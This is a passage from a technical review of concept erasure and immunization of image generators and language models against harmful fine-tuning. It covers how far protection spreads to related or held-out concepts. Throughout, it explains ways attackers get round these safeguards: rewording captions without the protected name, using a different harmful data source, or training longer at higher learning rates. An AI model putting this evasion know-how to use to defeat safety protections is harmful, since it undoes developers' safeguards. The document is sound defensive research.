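Bui and colleagues tested how erasing one concept affects others, using 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of each class and counted how often a classifier placed the right label among its top five. Erasing the English springer clearly reduced the model's ability to draw the other dogs, but did not affect its ability to draw most of the vehicles and buildings. The same pattern held across the groups and in a later version of Stable Diffusion.

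They also found that erasing one class could harm a second class more than erasing the second harmed the first. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so no cut-off on it can fully predict the damage.

Bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) and oboes were exceptions to the local pattern. The model got worse at drawing both no matter which concept Bui and colleagues erased, apparently because it already drew them badly. The same effect could mislead someone testing a category safeguard. Guillaumin is less famous than Monet, and a generator may imitate him poorly to begin with. If it gets worse at imitating Guillaumin after a developer erases seven other Impressionists, the reason may be his obscurity rather than his style. An equally obscure painter from another movement would be a useful control.

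Saha and colleagues measured the effect of distance on a larger scale, with six erasure methods and 5,056 prompts. Before erasure, the generator correctly drew the concepts they wanted to preserve about 92% of the time. Afterwards, it did so between 53% and 68% of the time, depending on the erasure method and on the model that judged the pictures. Accuracy was lower for concepts closer to the erased one, whether the researchers measured closeness by text vectors or by the number of attributes that differed. For example, erasing "red car" made the generator less accurate at drawing "red bus".

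Erasing a concept badly damages the model's ability to generate closely similar ones. When Shi and colleagues erased one dog breed, nine earlier methods cut accuracy on the other breeds from 100% to between 42% and 74%. For flowers, the range was 54% to 82%. Their own method restores part of what the erasure removes, along the directions of concepts similar to the target, and kept accuracy at 76% to 84% across the four tests. However, part of the method runs during generation, so anyone who has downloaded the weights could omit that part.

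The closest evidence to the Impressionist example comes from *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), which erased 15 artists and then prompted for others with similar styles. A CLIP classifier recognized the similar artists in 69% of the original model's pictures. After erasure, this fell to between 23% and 61%, depending on the method. The fall was smaller for visually similar objects, from 85% to between 64% and 83%.

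Among the five methods, those that removed the target artist more thoroughly always did more harm to similar artists. The method that harmed similar artists most left the target recognizable in 9% of pictures, while the one that harmed them least left it recognizable in 21%. With only five methods, this could be partly chance, but it fits the idea that neighbouring styles depend on many of the same parts of the model.

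In one of Amara and colleagues' sample results, erasing Degas noticeably changed the style of the generator's imitations of Cassatt. They treat this as damage because they wanted to keep Cassatt, but a developer trying to block Impressionism would welcome the spillover to a held-out member. The result is evidence of protection only before adaptation, though, because they didn't test whether someone could teach the model Cassatt's style again. Erasing Van Gogh can harm imitations of Cézanne in the same way, which would be unwelcome if Cézanne were permitted.

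Zhang and colleagues offer a possible reason why styles are hard to isolate. They took a model with a concept erased, copied its 16 cross-attention units one at a time into the original model, and measured how much each copy weakened the erased concept. On average, the most influential unit accounted for 72% of the total effect for celebrities but only 24% for artists' styles. Removing a style apparently requires changing more units, and each change could also affect neighbouring concepts.

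### Choosing where the erased concept goes

Many erasure methods redirect the unwanted name to something else, called an anchor. For example, the generator might respond to "corgi" as it would to "dog" or to an empty caption. Zhang and colleagues varied only the anchor for ten targets and measured how far the model's response fell for the target, its close neighbours and unrelated concepts. All values are in per cent.

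| Type of anchor | Example for "corgi" | Fall for target | Fall for neighbours | Fall for unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the target | Welsh corgi | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Something that looks similar | dachshund | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| General term or empty caption | dog | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Distinct member of the same class | poodle | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Something unrelated | banana | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

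Neighbouring concepts were always damaged six to ten times as much as unrelated ones. Distant anchors removed the target most strongly but also did the most damage, while distinct members of the same class gave the best ratio of intended to unintended effect. Bui and colleagues also found that closely related anchors preserved other concepts best. When they erased five of ten object classes at once with AGE, which searches for such anchors automatically, the other five remained recognizable in 95.6% of pictures, compared with 97.6% originally and between 50% and 80% with earlier methods.

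Redirecting a targeted concept to its parent class didn't reliably protect permitted concepts in the same category. Redirecting "English springer" to "dog" still harmed images of other dogs. Amara and colleagues tried "Post-Impressionism" as an anchor for Van Gogh, and the model's images were still often poor for the artists it was supposed to keep.

*SELECT* also adds several other members of the class to a list of concepts to preserve. For the corgi, these are the poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua and pug. With this combination, a classifier recognized the erased object in 0.5% of pictures on average over nine targets, compared with 36% for a fixed general anchor, and the neighbours were also preserved slightly better.

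That method works well for removing corgis while keeping other dogs, but applied to Monet, it would put Renoir, Sisley and perhaps Cassatt on the preserve list. When Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and 100 artists, they left out the extra preserve lists because some of the suggested neighbours were also on the list to erase. The more of a category a developer lists for erasure, the fewer close neighbours the developer can safely preserve.

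Preserving neighbouring concepts can weaken the erasure, even when those concepts really are permitted. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the preserve list one by one. The pictures of similar animals improved, though distortions remained, and cats gradually reappeared. Erasing "cat" together with its synonyms distorted similar animals less than erasing "cat" alone, but erasing it together with unrelated concepts did not. This is encouraging for lists of related concepts, though synonyms of one concept are much more closely related than seven painters are.

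### What a category-wide version would change

A developer who wanted MIMA or GIFT to cover Impressionism would need to start with the preserve set. They should leave out "Impressionist painting" and any generic prompt likely to produce Impressionist pictures, and instead include permitted concepts from just outside the boundary, such as Cézanne, as well as distant ones, such as Hokusai. The cat experiment suggests adding the near ones sparingly and checking after each addition whether the listed painters have become easier to recover.

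The method should also preserve the right ability. GIFT's safe steps keep the model good at drawing safe pictures, but users should also be able to teach it permitted styles. One could simulate harmless adaptation alongside the attacks. Let $\theta'_i$ be the weights after a short training run on concept $i$, starting from the released weights $\theta$. A possible objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{listed}}\min\big(L(x_n,c_n;\theta'_n),\,b\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{permitted}}L(x_k,c_k;\theta'_k).$$

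The first sum rewards a large error after someone trains on a listed painter. The cap $b$ stops the developer from raising the total by making the error very large for Monet alone. The second sum penalizes errors after someone trains on a permitted painter, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Unlike MIMA's regularization captions, the permitted concepts here directly affect the weights that the developer releases.

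This objective still does not include Cassatt. To encourage protection to spread, the developer could leave Sisley and Caillebotte out of the sums and choose the learning rate, $\lambda$ and the length of training by how hard those two become to learn. Zheng and Yeh's tuning had the opposite aim, since MRSGR counts every unlisted concept as one to preserve. Cassatt, Bazille and Guillaumin would have to stay out of both the sums and the tuning to serve as a fair final test.

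This sketch is untested and can't resolve every borderline case. For example, Pissarro and Cézanne painted side by side in the 1870s, sometimes the same views. If a generator relies on the same features for both, making Pissarro hard to learn will make Cézanne harder to learn too, and the developer will have to decide whether protecting Pissarro matters more than keeping Cézanne learnable.

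## Has blocking been tested on held-out members of a category?

A developer can test whether immunizing a model against Pissarro and other Impressionists also protects Cassatt by leaving her out of the immunization and then trying to teach the model her style. The model could fail to learn her style for several reasons, so most of the experiment's design goes into distinguishing between them.

### Designing the test

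With ten Impressionists to work with, the developer immunizes the model against nine and then fine-tunes it on the tenth, as an attacker would. The same attack, with the same number of pictures and training steps, has to be run on three comparisons:

- The held-out painter in a model without immunization, to show how well the attack works when nothing resists it.
- A listed painter in the immunized model, to show how strong the protection is where the developer aimed it.
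- A permitted painter who is as similar to the listed ones as the held-out painter is. The ordinary and immunized models should both learn this painter, to show how much of the effect stops at the category's boundary.

The developer then repeats the procedure with a different painter left out, until each of the ten has been left out once. Leaving out only one painter could give a misleading result, because Cassatt painted mostly figures and Guillaumin is obscure. MIMA's runs with three concepts took about 13 minutes each. If the time grows in proportion to the list, a run with nine painters would take about 40 minutes and all ten runs less than seven hours, provided the graphics processor has enough memory for nine attacked copies.

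To find a permitted painter who is equally similar, the developer should measure similarity in the original model, separately for captions and pictures, since the two can disagree. The original model should also learn both painters about equally well, because immunization has little to prevent if the model can barely learn one of them.

Erasure complicates the comparison further. If the developer erases nine painters, including Monet, but not Cassatt, the model no longer draws Monets on request but may still draw passable Cassatts before any attack. Erasing all ten and the permitted painter, then immunizing against nine, would give every attack the same starting point and isolate the effect of immunization. But a developer who doesn't know every Impressionist can't do this before a real release. A second test that leaves Cassatt out of both steps would be closer to practice.

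The developer also needs repeated runs. When Li and colleagues measured IMMA's SGR for five artists, the standard deviations ranged from 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 3 points for each painter and the errors were independent, the developer would need 18 runs per painter to reduce the standard error of the difference between two painters to one point.

### A worked example

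Suppose the test produced the results below. The numbers are invented.

| Painter | Role | Similarity without immunization | Similarity with immunization | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Listed | 0.800 | 0.608 | 24% |
| Cassatt | Held out | 0.800 | 0.680 | 15% |
| Cézanne | Permitted neighbour | 0.800 | 0.696 | 13% |

Cassatt's SGR of 15% is more than half of Monet's 24%, but it is also close to the 13% for Cézanne, whom users should still be able to teach the model. Only the 2-point difference between Cassatt and Cézanne could reflect membership of the category, and it could easily be noise. More likely, immunization made the model worse at learning styles in general.

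Testing Hokusai as well would show how general the damage is. If his SGR were 12%, the model would have become worse at learning even very different styles. If it were 1%, the damage would be limited to painters whose styles resemble those of the listed painters, Impressionist or not. Either way, the protection would not match the category the developer chose. Results of 24% for Monet, 15% for Cassatt and 3% for Cézanne would be much better evidence of category coverage, although an attacker might still be able to generate usable images in Cassatt's style at an SGR of 15%.

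A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests blocking on held-out members of a category in an image generator. Zheng and Yeh, Abdalla and colleagues, and Li and colleagues mostly attacked concepts that the developer had listed. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers and language models.

### Restricting a whole group of classes

Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024), in *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*, tried to make whole groups of related classes hard to learn. In few-shot classification, someone teaches a network already trained on a large collection of images to recognize new classes from a few labelled examples. One such method, ProtoNet, averages the features of each class's examples and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

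Their method, Learning to Obstruct (LTO), simulates this learning and adjusts the network's starting weights so that it goes badly for the restricted classes. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the restricted classes, $\mathcal{R}'$ for all the others, and $F$ for the few-shot learner. In simplified notation, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\mathcal{R}'}(\tilde\theta)-L_{\mathcal{R}}(\tilde\theta)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \tilde\theta=F(\theta;D_{\mathrm{fsc}}).$$

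The learner starts from the weights $\theta$, trains on a batch of labelled pictures $D_{\mathrm{fsc}}$ and ends with $\tilde\theta$. The developer then measures the error on other pictures and changes $\theta$ to lower it on permitted classes and raise it on restricted ones. Unlike IMMA and MIMA, LTO rewards the model for learning permitted classes after release. It also simulates longer attacks, and in the ProtoNet tests the learner took 20 training steps for each update to the starting weights, instead of one.

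For ImageNet, Zheng, Yang and Yeh used ten superclasses of 38 classes each, including dogs, birds, clothing and vehicles. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, they used its twenty standard groups of five classes. The flower group, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. They restricted one group at a time and reserved the first group in each collection for tuning the method.

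Their main measure is the *drop ratio*. If $\delta_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the number of percentage points by which LTO lowers accuracy on the restricted classes, and $\delta_{\mathcal{R}'}$ the number by which it lowers accuracy on the others, then

$$\Delta@\beta=\frac{\delta_{\mathcal{R}}}{\delta_{\mathcal{R}'}}.$$

They calculate this at the point in LTO's training when the loss on the other classes is closest to $\beta$ points, usually 2. A ratio of 1 means that the loss was equal for restricted and permitted classes. In the invented painter example, the same calculation on the SGRs gives 24/13, or about 1.8, for Monet, but only 15/13, or about 1.2, for Cassatt.

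The table gives average drop ratios over nine groups. The first baseline only raises the error on the restricted classes. The second is also meant to keep the error low on the other classes, but it does not simulate a learner. CoOp and Tip-Adapter are methods for adapting CLIP to new classes.

| Images | Learner | Raise error only | No simulated learner | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ProtoNet, 1 example per class | 1.10 | 3.77 | 4.42 |
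| ImageNet | ProtoNet, 5 examples | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| ImageNet | MetaOptNet, 1 example | 1.95 | 8.65 | 8.85 |
| ImageNet | MetaOptNet, 5 examples | 1.94 | 10.11 | 13.40 |
| ImageNet | CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.80 | 2.32 | 7.65 |
| ImageNet | CLIP with CoOp | 1.19 | 2.73 | 4.58 |
| ImageNet | CLIP with Tip-Adapter | 2.16 | 2.75 | 5.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 1.48 | 6.57 | 11.99 |
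| CIFAR-100 | CLIP with CoOp | 1.80 | 6.15 | 6.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP with Tip-Adapter | 2.08 | 4.43 | 10.16 |

LTO had the highest average in every row. For CLIP on ImageNet, its ratios correspond to losses of roughly 15, 9 and 12 points on the restricted classes, compared with about 2 points on the other classes. The paper's text presents the ratios themselves as percentage reductions in performance. Raising the error on restricted classes without protecting the others gave ratios close to 1 in several tests, meaning that it damaged permitted classes almost as much as restricted ones.

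The ratios for MetaOptNet are harder to interpret. The other classes did not lose 2 points within the 200 steps of obstruction, so the researchers calculated the ratios at the last step instead. Dividing by a very small loss can produce a large ratio even when the restricted classes have lost little. For example, if the restricted classes lose 5 points and the others lose 0.4, the ratio is 12.5.

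Protection also failed in some cases, which the averages don't show. With ProtoNet and five examples per class, the ratio for buildings and other structures was 0.05, so the restricted classes were almost unaffected while the others got worse. More data also weakened the protection. When the learner had four times as many examples per class, the ratio for mammals under ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP fell from 9.93 to 2.82.

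### Were any restricted classes held out?

The LTO experiments restrict whole groups and show that one model can resist learning 38 related classes at once, far more than MIMA's three. But they don't appear to test a class that LTO had not used.

In the CLIP experiments, LTO, the few-shot learner and the final evaluation all had access to every class. For each class, LTO used five pictures and the learner used five others. The learner's pictures of tulips, for example, were new, but LTO had already used other pictures of tulips.

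The ProtoNet and MetaOptNet tests are easier to misread, because Zheng, Yang and Yeh call the evaluation classes "novel". Those classes were new to the few-shot learner, which had first trained on other classes, but not to LTO. According to the appendix, LTO used 70% of the images in each class and left 30% for the learner and the evaluation. Each of LTO's simulated tasks contained one restricted class and four others. So these tests, too, seem to have measured protection against new pictures of listed classes.

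The ImageNet experiments do, however, include some unlisted dogs. The dog group contains 38 of ImageNet's more than one hundred breeds. Most of the 38 are hounds and terriers, and the English springer, for example, is not among them. Zheng, Yang and Yeh count every class outside the restricted group as one to preserve, so when they obstruct the 38 breeds, the objective rewards the network for learning springers well.

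If springers became harder to learn anyway, that would be good evidence of spillover, but the published average could not show it. For CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning, the drop ratio for dogs was 4.84, which means the listed breeds lost about 10 points. If the roughly 80 unlisted breeds had lost just as much, they would have contributed only 0.8 points to the average loss across the 962 classes outside the group. The average loss could therefore have been 2 points whether the protection reached all of the unlisted breeds or none of them. Separate scores for these breeds would show whether the protection reached them, at least for a method designed to preserve them.

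A cleaner test would leave one class out of each CIFAR-100 group. For flowers, the developer would restrict orchids, poppies, roses and sunflowers, keep tulips out of both parts of the objective, and then try to teach the network tulips. Doing this for every class would take 100 runs, or about 28 hours on one graphics processor at the reported 1,000 seconds or so per run. For some groups, it would be easy to find a similar permitted class to use as a control. Buses and streetcars belong to different vehicle groups, so streetcars could be the control when buses are held out.

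### Blond hair and brown hair

The same paper reports results for individual unlisted concepts in one experiment. Zheng, Yang and Yeh applied LTO to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for features such as hats, beards and hair colour. They chose twelve of these attributes and restricted one at a time while trying to preserve the other eleven. After the network had learned from labelled examples, they measured how often it gave a face with an attribute a higher score than a face without it. Restricting baldness, for example, lowered the figure for baldness from 77% to 63%, while the figures for hats and glasses fell by no more than 2 points.

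They then divided the loss for each of the other attributes by the loss for the restricted one. They report that blond hair was hard to obstruct without also obstructing brown hair, and attribute this to the similar colours. Grey hair was also strongly linked with baldness, and having no beard with being young.

This is more direct evidence of spillover than the erasure studies provide, because the researchers measured performance after the network had a chance to learn. Brown hair became harder to learn even though the objective rewarded learning it. This spillover would help a developer who wanted to block every hair colour but had listed only blond.

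But it does not show that protection covers hair colour as a category. Black hair is also a hair colour, but Zheng, Yang and Yeh do not mention it among the strongly linked pairs. Grey hair and baldness don't look alike, but they may be linked because both are more common among older men, just as youth and beardlessness often go together. Spillover of this kind depends on which features appear together in the photographs and may extend beyond any category a developer has in mind.

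Obstructing blond hair may also have damaged other attributes quite generally. The drop ratio for blond hair was only 1.62, and the denominator seems to be the average loss over the other eleven attributes. If so, those attributes lost on average 62% as much as blond hair did. Brown hair alone could account for this only if it had lost almost seven times as much as blond hair. More probably, several attributes were damaged, with brown hair among the worst affected. Similarly, in the invented result for Cassatt and Cézanne, most of the apparent protection was damage that also reached permitted concepts.

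When brown hair was the restricted attribute, the ratio was 10.01, which suggests that the blocking was much more selective. But the other eleven attributes could together have lost 1.1 times as much as brown hair, so blond hair alone might have lost as much as brown hair did. The ratios ranged from 31.64 for pale skin to 0.08 for grey hair, where the attributes meant to be preserved lost far more than the one meant to be blocked. The eleven reported ratios average about 6.6, but the paper gives 8.04, apparently because the researchers divided the total by nine. The paper is also inconsistent about whether they measured these ratios when the other attributes had lost 2 points or 5.

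### Leaving out types of harm in language models

Language-model researchers have come closer to the full test. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues proposed four conditions for an immunized language model. It should resist harmful fine-tuning, perform as well as before on harmless tasks, remain trainable on those tasks, and resist attacks that use harmful data the developer didn't have. They call the last condition generalization. A defence built with one harmful data set should withstand fine-tuning on another that shares no examples with it.

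Under that definition, the attacker may have new questions about a type of harm the developer listed, or questions about a type the developer left out. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* separates these two cases in its guidelines and suggests testing the second by leaving out one type of harm, such as animal abuse, and using it for the attack. A test of category coverage also needs the model to be trainable, meaning it can still learn harmless tasks. The paper considers trainability optional because a model without it may still be safe from attackers.

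Rosati, Wehner and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama-2-7B-chat in *Representation Noising* (2024). Their defence is the original, text-based version of the noising in GIFT. They used BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset that sorts harmful material into 14 types, and left five types out of the defence. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples of a type they had left out, and a classifier scored how harmful the resulting answers were.

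The table gives the scores at the highest of the three learning rates tested. The last row shows listed harms for comparison and comes from the main experiment, in which the attack used the same examples as the defence.

| Type of harm in the attack | Without defence | With defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime (held out) | 0.77 | 0.13 | 83% |
| Privacy (held out) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 84% |
| Toxic language (held out) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 85% |
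| Violence (held out) | 0.74 | 0.14 | 81% |
| Sexually explicit (held out) | 0.76 | 0.00 | 100% |
| All types (listed) | 0.74 | 0.11 | 85% |

Protection was about as strong for the held-out types as for the listed ones. In another test, the researchers defended the model with 5,000 randomly chosen examples and attacked it with 5,000 others, and the score was 0.10. Attacking with an unfamiliar type of harm was therefore little more effective than attacking with unfamiliar questions. The researchers do not say whether they left out all five types together or one at a time, so the defence could have included nine types or thirteen.

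The zero for sexually explicit material may overstate the protection, because a classifier can give a low score to garbled text as well as to a refusal. The researchers report garbled text with scores of 0.00 in some of the other attacks on defended models, but they don't say that it occurred here.

General damage does not seem to explain the results as a whole. The defended model learned five harmless tasks as well as the ordinary model did, including turning descriptions of video games and restaurants into structured data. But these tasks are very different from answering harmful questions, which makes them distant controls, like Hokusai, rather than close ones, like Cézanne. A closer control would be to fine-tune the model on safe questions about dangerous subjects, such as how investigators trace a bomb.

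The defence may have affected such permitted neighbours. The researchers asked both models safe questions that sound dangerous, without fine-tuning them first. The ordinary model fully answered 88% of the questions, and the defended model 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, which rose from 4% to 17%. These results show that the defended model responded differently to requests, but not whether it also became harder to teach safe answers on these subjects.

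### The same harms from another source

The good results also depended on where the attacker's examples came from. The held-out types were new to the defence but came from the same collection as the listed ones. Rosati and colleagues therefore tried HEX-PHI, a separate collection of 330 harmful questions. It covers similar subjects to BeaverTails, plus a few others such as malware.

The attack used 100 examples and made 25 passes over them. When the examples came from BeaverTails, the harmfulness score after the attack was 0.06. When they came from HEX-PHI, it was 0.74, about as high as for an undefended model in the main experiment. Extending the defence with 230 other HEX-PHI examples lowered the score to 0.01.

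The defence blocked new types of harm from a familiar source but failed against mostly familiar types from a new source. This suggests that it had learned something about the BeaverTails examples besides their harmful content. The questions' wording and the answers could each have contributed, but the experiment does not separate their effects. Alpaca-7B, a language model, wrote the harmful answers in BeaverTails, while a version of Llama-2 that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful data wrote those for HEX-PHI.

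Protection transferred even less reliably to a different task. The researchers defended a model using BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it to continue toxic passages. At the lowest learning rate, its toxicity score reached 0.63, compared with 0.40 for a model without the defence. At the two higher rates, the defended model scored slightly lower than the undefended one, but both scored at least 0.65. A defence based on toxic passages almost completely blocked the weakest attack with BeaverTails questions, but the stronger attacks reached scores of 0.43 and 0.64.

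The defence was also fragile against attacks with familiar data. An attack with 10,000 examples and a learning rate almost four times the highest in the table raised the score to 0.74. The published results use a single random seed. With one alternative seed, the defence withstood longer attacks, but with another it failed after a single pass at the highest learning rate in the table. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to the seed and did not average over seeds, so the close match between held-out and listed harms might not recur if the experiment were repeated.

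The HEX-PHI result suggests that the choice of held-out pictures matters when testing an image generator. If a test on Cassatt used only generated pictures, as Zheng and Yeh's relearning experiments did, her pictures would share a source and caption format with those of the nine listed painters, much as the held-out harms did in BeaverTails. Immunization might then block the generated Cassatt pictures but fail against photographs of her actual paintings with captions written by someone else.

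## Does protection hold for new images and different descriptions?

Blocking a listed painter such as Monet when the attacker brings new pictures or captions is easier than blocking an unlisted one such as Cassatt, because the style stays the same. But a safeguard could fail when the attacker describes Monet's style without naming him and still work when the attacker names Cassatt. Captioning her pictures "an artwork by Mary Cassatt" keeps most of the wording the developer used for Monet, while a description of Monet's style may share no words with it. The attacker can also describe Cassatt's style without naming her, and a category safeguard would have to withstand that as well.

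### The same artists with new pictures or new captions

Li and colleagues tested how IMMA, MIMA and a newer method called CLAMP hold up against such changes. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, designed CLAMP to resist attackers who train for thousands of steps, since earlier methods simulate only short attacks. CLAMP tries to make each step of harmful training smaller than the one before, which limits how far the attacker can get. Suppose the first step has length $d$ and each later step is at most $r$ times as long as the previous one, with $r$ below 1. However long the attack lasts, the total distance is then at most

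$$d\,(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\frac{d}{1-r}.$$

With $r=0.9$, the attacker never gets farther than ten times the length of the first step. This illustration is simplified, but Sarker and colleagues use the same idea to calculate a limit on the attack beyond the steps they simulate. They also shape the loss so that it curves unfavourably along the directions harmful training would take. In their experiments, CLAMP withstood long attacks on image generators, classifiers and language models, and the models stayed useful and trainable. However, the shrinking of the steps is a local property, and the developer can build it only from the harmful examples at hand.

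Li and colleagues, who include one of CLAMP's designers, tested IMMA and CLAMP on five artists. In the original test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates the attacker's pictures, and the caption names the artist. One variation uses pictures generated by SDXL instead. The other keeps the original pictures but uses a caption that describes the style without naming the artist. The table gives the SGR in per cent, averaged over CLIP, DINO and one minus LPIPS.

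| Artist | IMMA, original test | IMMA, new pictures | IMMA, new caption | CLAMP, original test | CLAMP, new pictures | CLAMP, new caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 17.6 | 15.5 | 6.5 | 18.4 | 12.8 | 7.9 |
| Tyler Edlin | 18.6 | 17.1 | 9.0 | 40.1 | 32.4 | 36.5 |
| Kilian Eng | 21.8 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 11.3 | 16.6 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.4 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 30.5 | 20.0 | 24.3 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.6 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 32.9 |
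| Average | 20.0 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

IMMA averages 20% in the original test, close to Zheng and Yeh's results, which average about 18% over the same three measures. A faulty reproduction of the method therefore probably doesn't explain the weaker protection in the other columns.

The SGR fell in all twenty comparisons. On average, IMMA lost a third of its protection with new pictures and more than half with new captions. CLAMP lost 28% with new pictures and 20% with new captions, but in both cases its remaining protection was slightly stronger than IMMA's in the original test. The losses varied widely between artists. With a new caption, CLAMP kept nine tenths of its protection for Edlin but less than half for Van Gogh. Some of the drops are also too small to be meaningful. With new pictures, IMMA's SGR for Van Gogh and Edlin fell by only about 2 points, and the standard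 deviations were between 2 and 3 points.

The results for new pictures are harder to interpret because the similarity scores still compare the output with reference pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SDXL may draw McKernan's style differently. If so, the attacker is teaching the model a slightly different style, and even an unimmunized model would match the references less well. The SGR could then fall because the unimmunized model did worse rather than because the immunized model learned more. Li and colleagues publish the underlying similarity scores for several other tests, but not for this one.

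Both sets of pictures also came from generators, so the test did not include photographs of real artworks. Li and colleagues ran a related experiment on image classifiers in which the attacker always trained on real photographs. They used the condition-number method of Zheng, Bai and colleagues to immunize a classifier against recognizing particular kinds of cars, other vehicles or flowers, once with real photographs and once with synthetic ones that an image generator had made from the class names.

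| Classes | SGR after immunizing with real photographs | SGR after immunizing with synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 21.0 | 6.7 |
| Flowers | 5.6 | −5.0 |
| Vehicle makes and models | 35.6 | 6.5 |

In this experiment, the developer listed every class but still lost most of the protection by using synthetic pictures. For flowers, immunization slightly helped the attacker. This loss matters for long lists because generating pictures from names is the easiest way to cover many painters, and Zheng and Yeh did this in their relearning experiments. Classifiers and generators differ, so it is uncertain how much protection an image generator would lose in the same way.

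### MIMA with new captions

Li and colleagues tested MIMA with new captions but not with new pictures. They immunized four models against groups of two or three artists and averaged the SGR over each group.

| Listed artists | Original caption | New caption |
|---|---|---|
| Eng, Kinkade and McKernan | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| McKernan and Van Gogh | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Eng, Monet and Edlin | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| Eng and McKernan | 25.3 | 6.1 |

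The mean fell by about three fifths, from 20.77% to 8.20%. The immunized models learned the styles better with the new captions. Their similarity to the references rose by 0.093 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with only 0.017 for the ordinary models.

Two of the groups differ only by one artist. After the change of caption, the SGR was 6.1% with Eng and McKernan on the list and 12.2% with Kinkade added. If the average for Eng and McKernan had stayed at 6.1%, Kinkade's SGR would have to be about 24%. Perhaps the longer list made the protection less dependent on exact wording, which would be encouraging for protecting a category. But this is a single comparison without scores for each artist, and the SGR could also be higher because the attacker had to learn three styles in one model instead of two.

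All these scores come from models that had already gone through some training. Because the developer erased each style by name, a detailed description might have produced something like the style even before the attack began. Some of what the immunized models appear to have learned could therefore be an ability they never lost. The result would be the same for the artist, but the developer would need to improve the erasure as well as the immunization.

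Li and colleagues also found that several other changes to the adaptation weakened the protection, and that some removed it entirely.

### Why the name matters so much

The immunized weights help explain the results. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the change to the key and value matrices acts on different text vectors. On a scale where a random vector scores about 1, the protected artist's name scored between 58 and 111, while other artists' names, in the same position in the same caption, scored between 11 and 15.

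Leaving out the name helps an attacker because most of the change acts on a text vector that the new caption lacks. Some of the change spilled over to other artists' names, which received far more of it than random vectors did. Cassatt's name might therefore get perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the effect that Monet's gets.

But that is weak evidence of protection for Cassatt. The caption's other words were the same for every artist, so some of the spillover may come from the shared wording rather than from similarity between the artists. Training can also undo a change in the output.

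### Immunizing with more captions

A developer who expects different captions can use several during immunization. Li and colleagues tried this with IMMA, dividing each artist's 20 pictures among five captions. All five included the artist's name but differed in other wording, such as whether they called the picture a painting or an illustration. They then repeated the attack, once with one of the five captions and once with the description without the name.

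| Artist | SGR with a listed caption | SGR with the name left out |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 20.0 | 6.5 |
| Tyler Edlin | 17.2 | 10.0 |
| Kilian Eng | 19.4 | 12.8 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Kelly McKernan | 22.1 | 10.3 |
| Average | 18.8 | 8.8 |

With a single caption, the average against the unnamed description was 9.1%, so the four extra captions made almost no difference. Adding captions does little if they all depend on the same word. For Impressionism, a developer could write a hundred captions for each of the seven listed painters and still leave the model unprotected against prompts that describe the paintings without naming the painter.

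The training captions did not include any descriptions without a name, so the experiment does not show that listing phrases can never work. A better test would immunize the model with several such descriptions of Monet and attack it with another that the developer had not used. Some of the attacker's descriptions also named an artistic movement, and a developer who wants to block a whole movement could easily put its name in the training captions. The experiment also did not test a new caption that names the artist, since the attack with a name used one of the five listed captions.

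Simulating a wider range of attacks might work better than listing captions. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes training an erased model against fine-tuning with different data sets, methods and settings. To avoid simulating every training step, it approximates the outcome of fine-tuning as the weights $\phi$ that minimize

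$$L(\phi)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ are the released weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from them. The developer can then estimate how a change to $\theta$ would affect the result of the attack. This might make the protection less dependent on one caption, provided the simulated data sets include captions that differ as much as a real attacker's would. Li and colleagues did not test GIFT, which also learns from the developer's own pictures and captions.

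### Synonyms and subclasses in erasure

Erasure researchers have tested changes of wording for longer, though they usually test the model as released, without fine-tuning it. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) require an erasure method to block both the unwanted name and its synonyms, a property they call generality.

The words around a name also carry information about it, and MACE accounts for this. Stable Diffusion can draw a puppy even after someone replaces the vector for "puppy" with the end-of-caption vector, because the text encoder has already mixed the meaning of "puppy" into that later vector. MACE therefore changes the key and value matrices so that the words around "airplane" behave as they would around a general term such as "sky". It then trains a separate LoRA correction for each unwanted concept and merges the corrections.

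Lu and colleagues tested generality by erasing ten everyday classes, one per model, and prompting each model with three synonyms of the erased class. The table shows how often, in per cent, a CLIP classifier recognized the erased class, and the results for the nine classes they wanted to keep.

| Erasure method | Erased name | Synonyms | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
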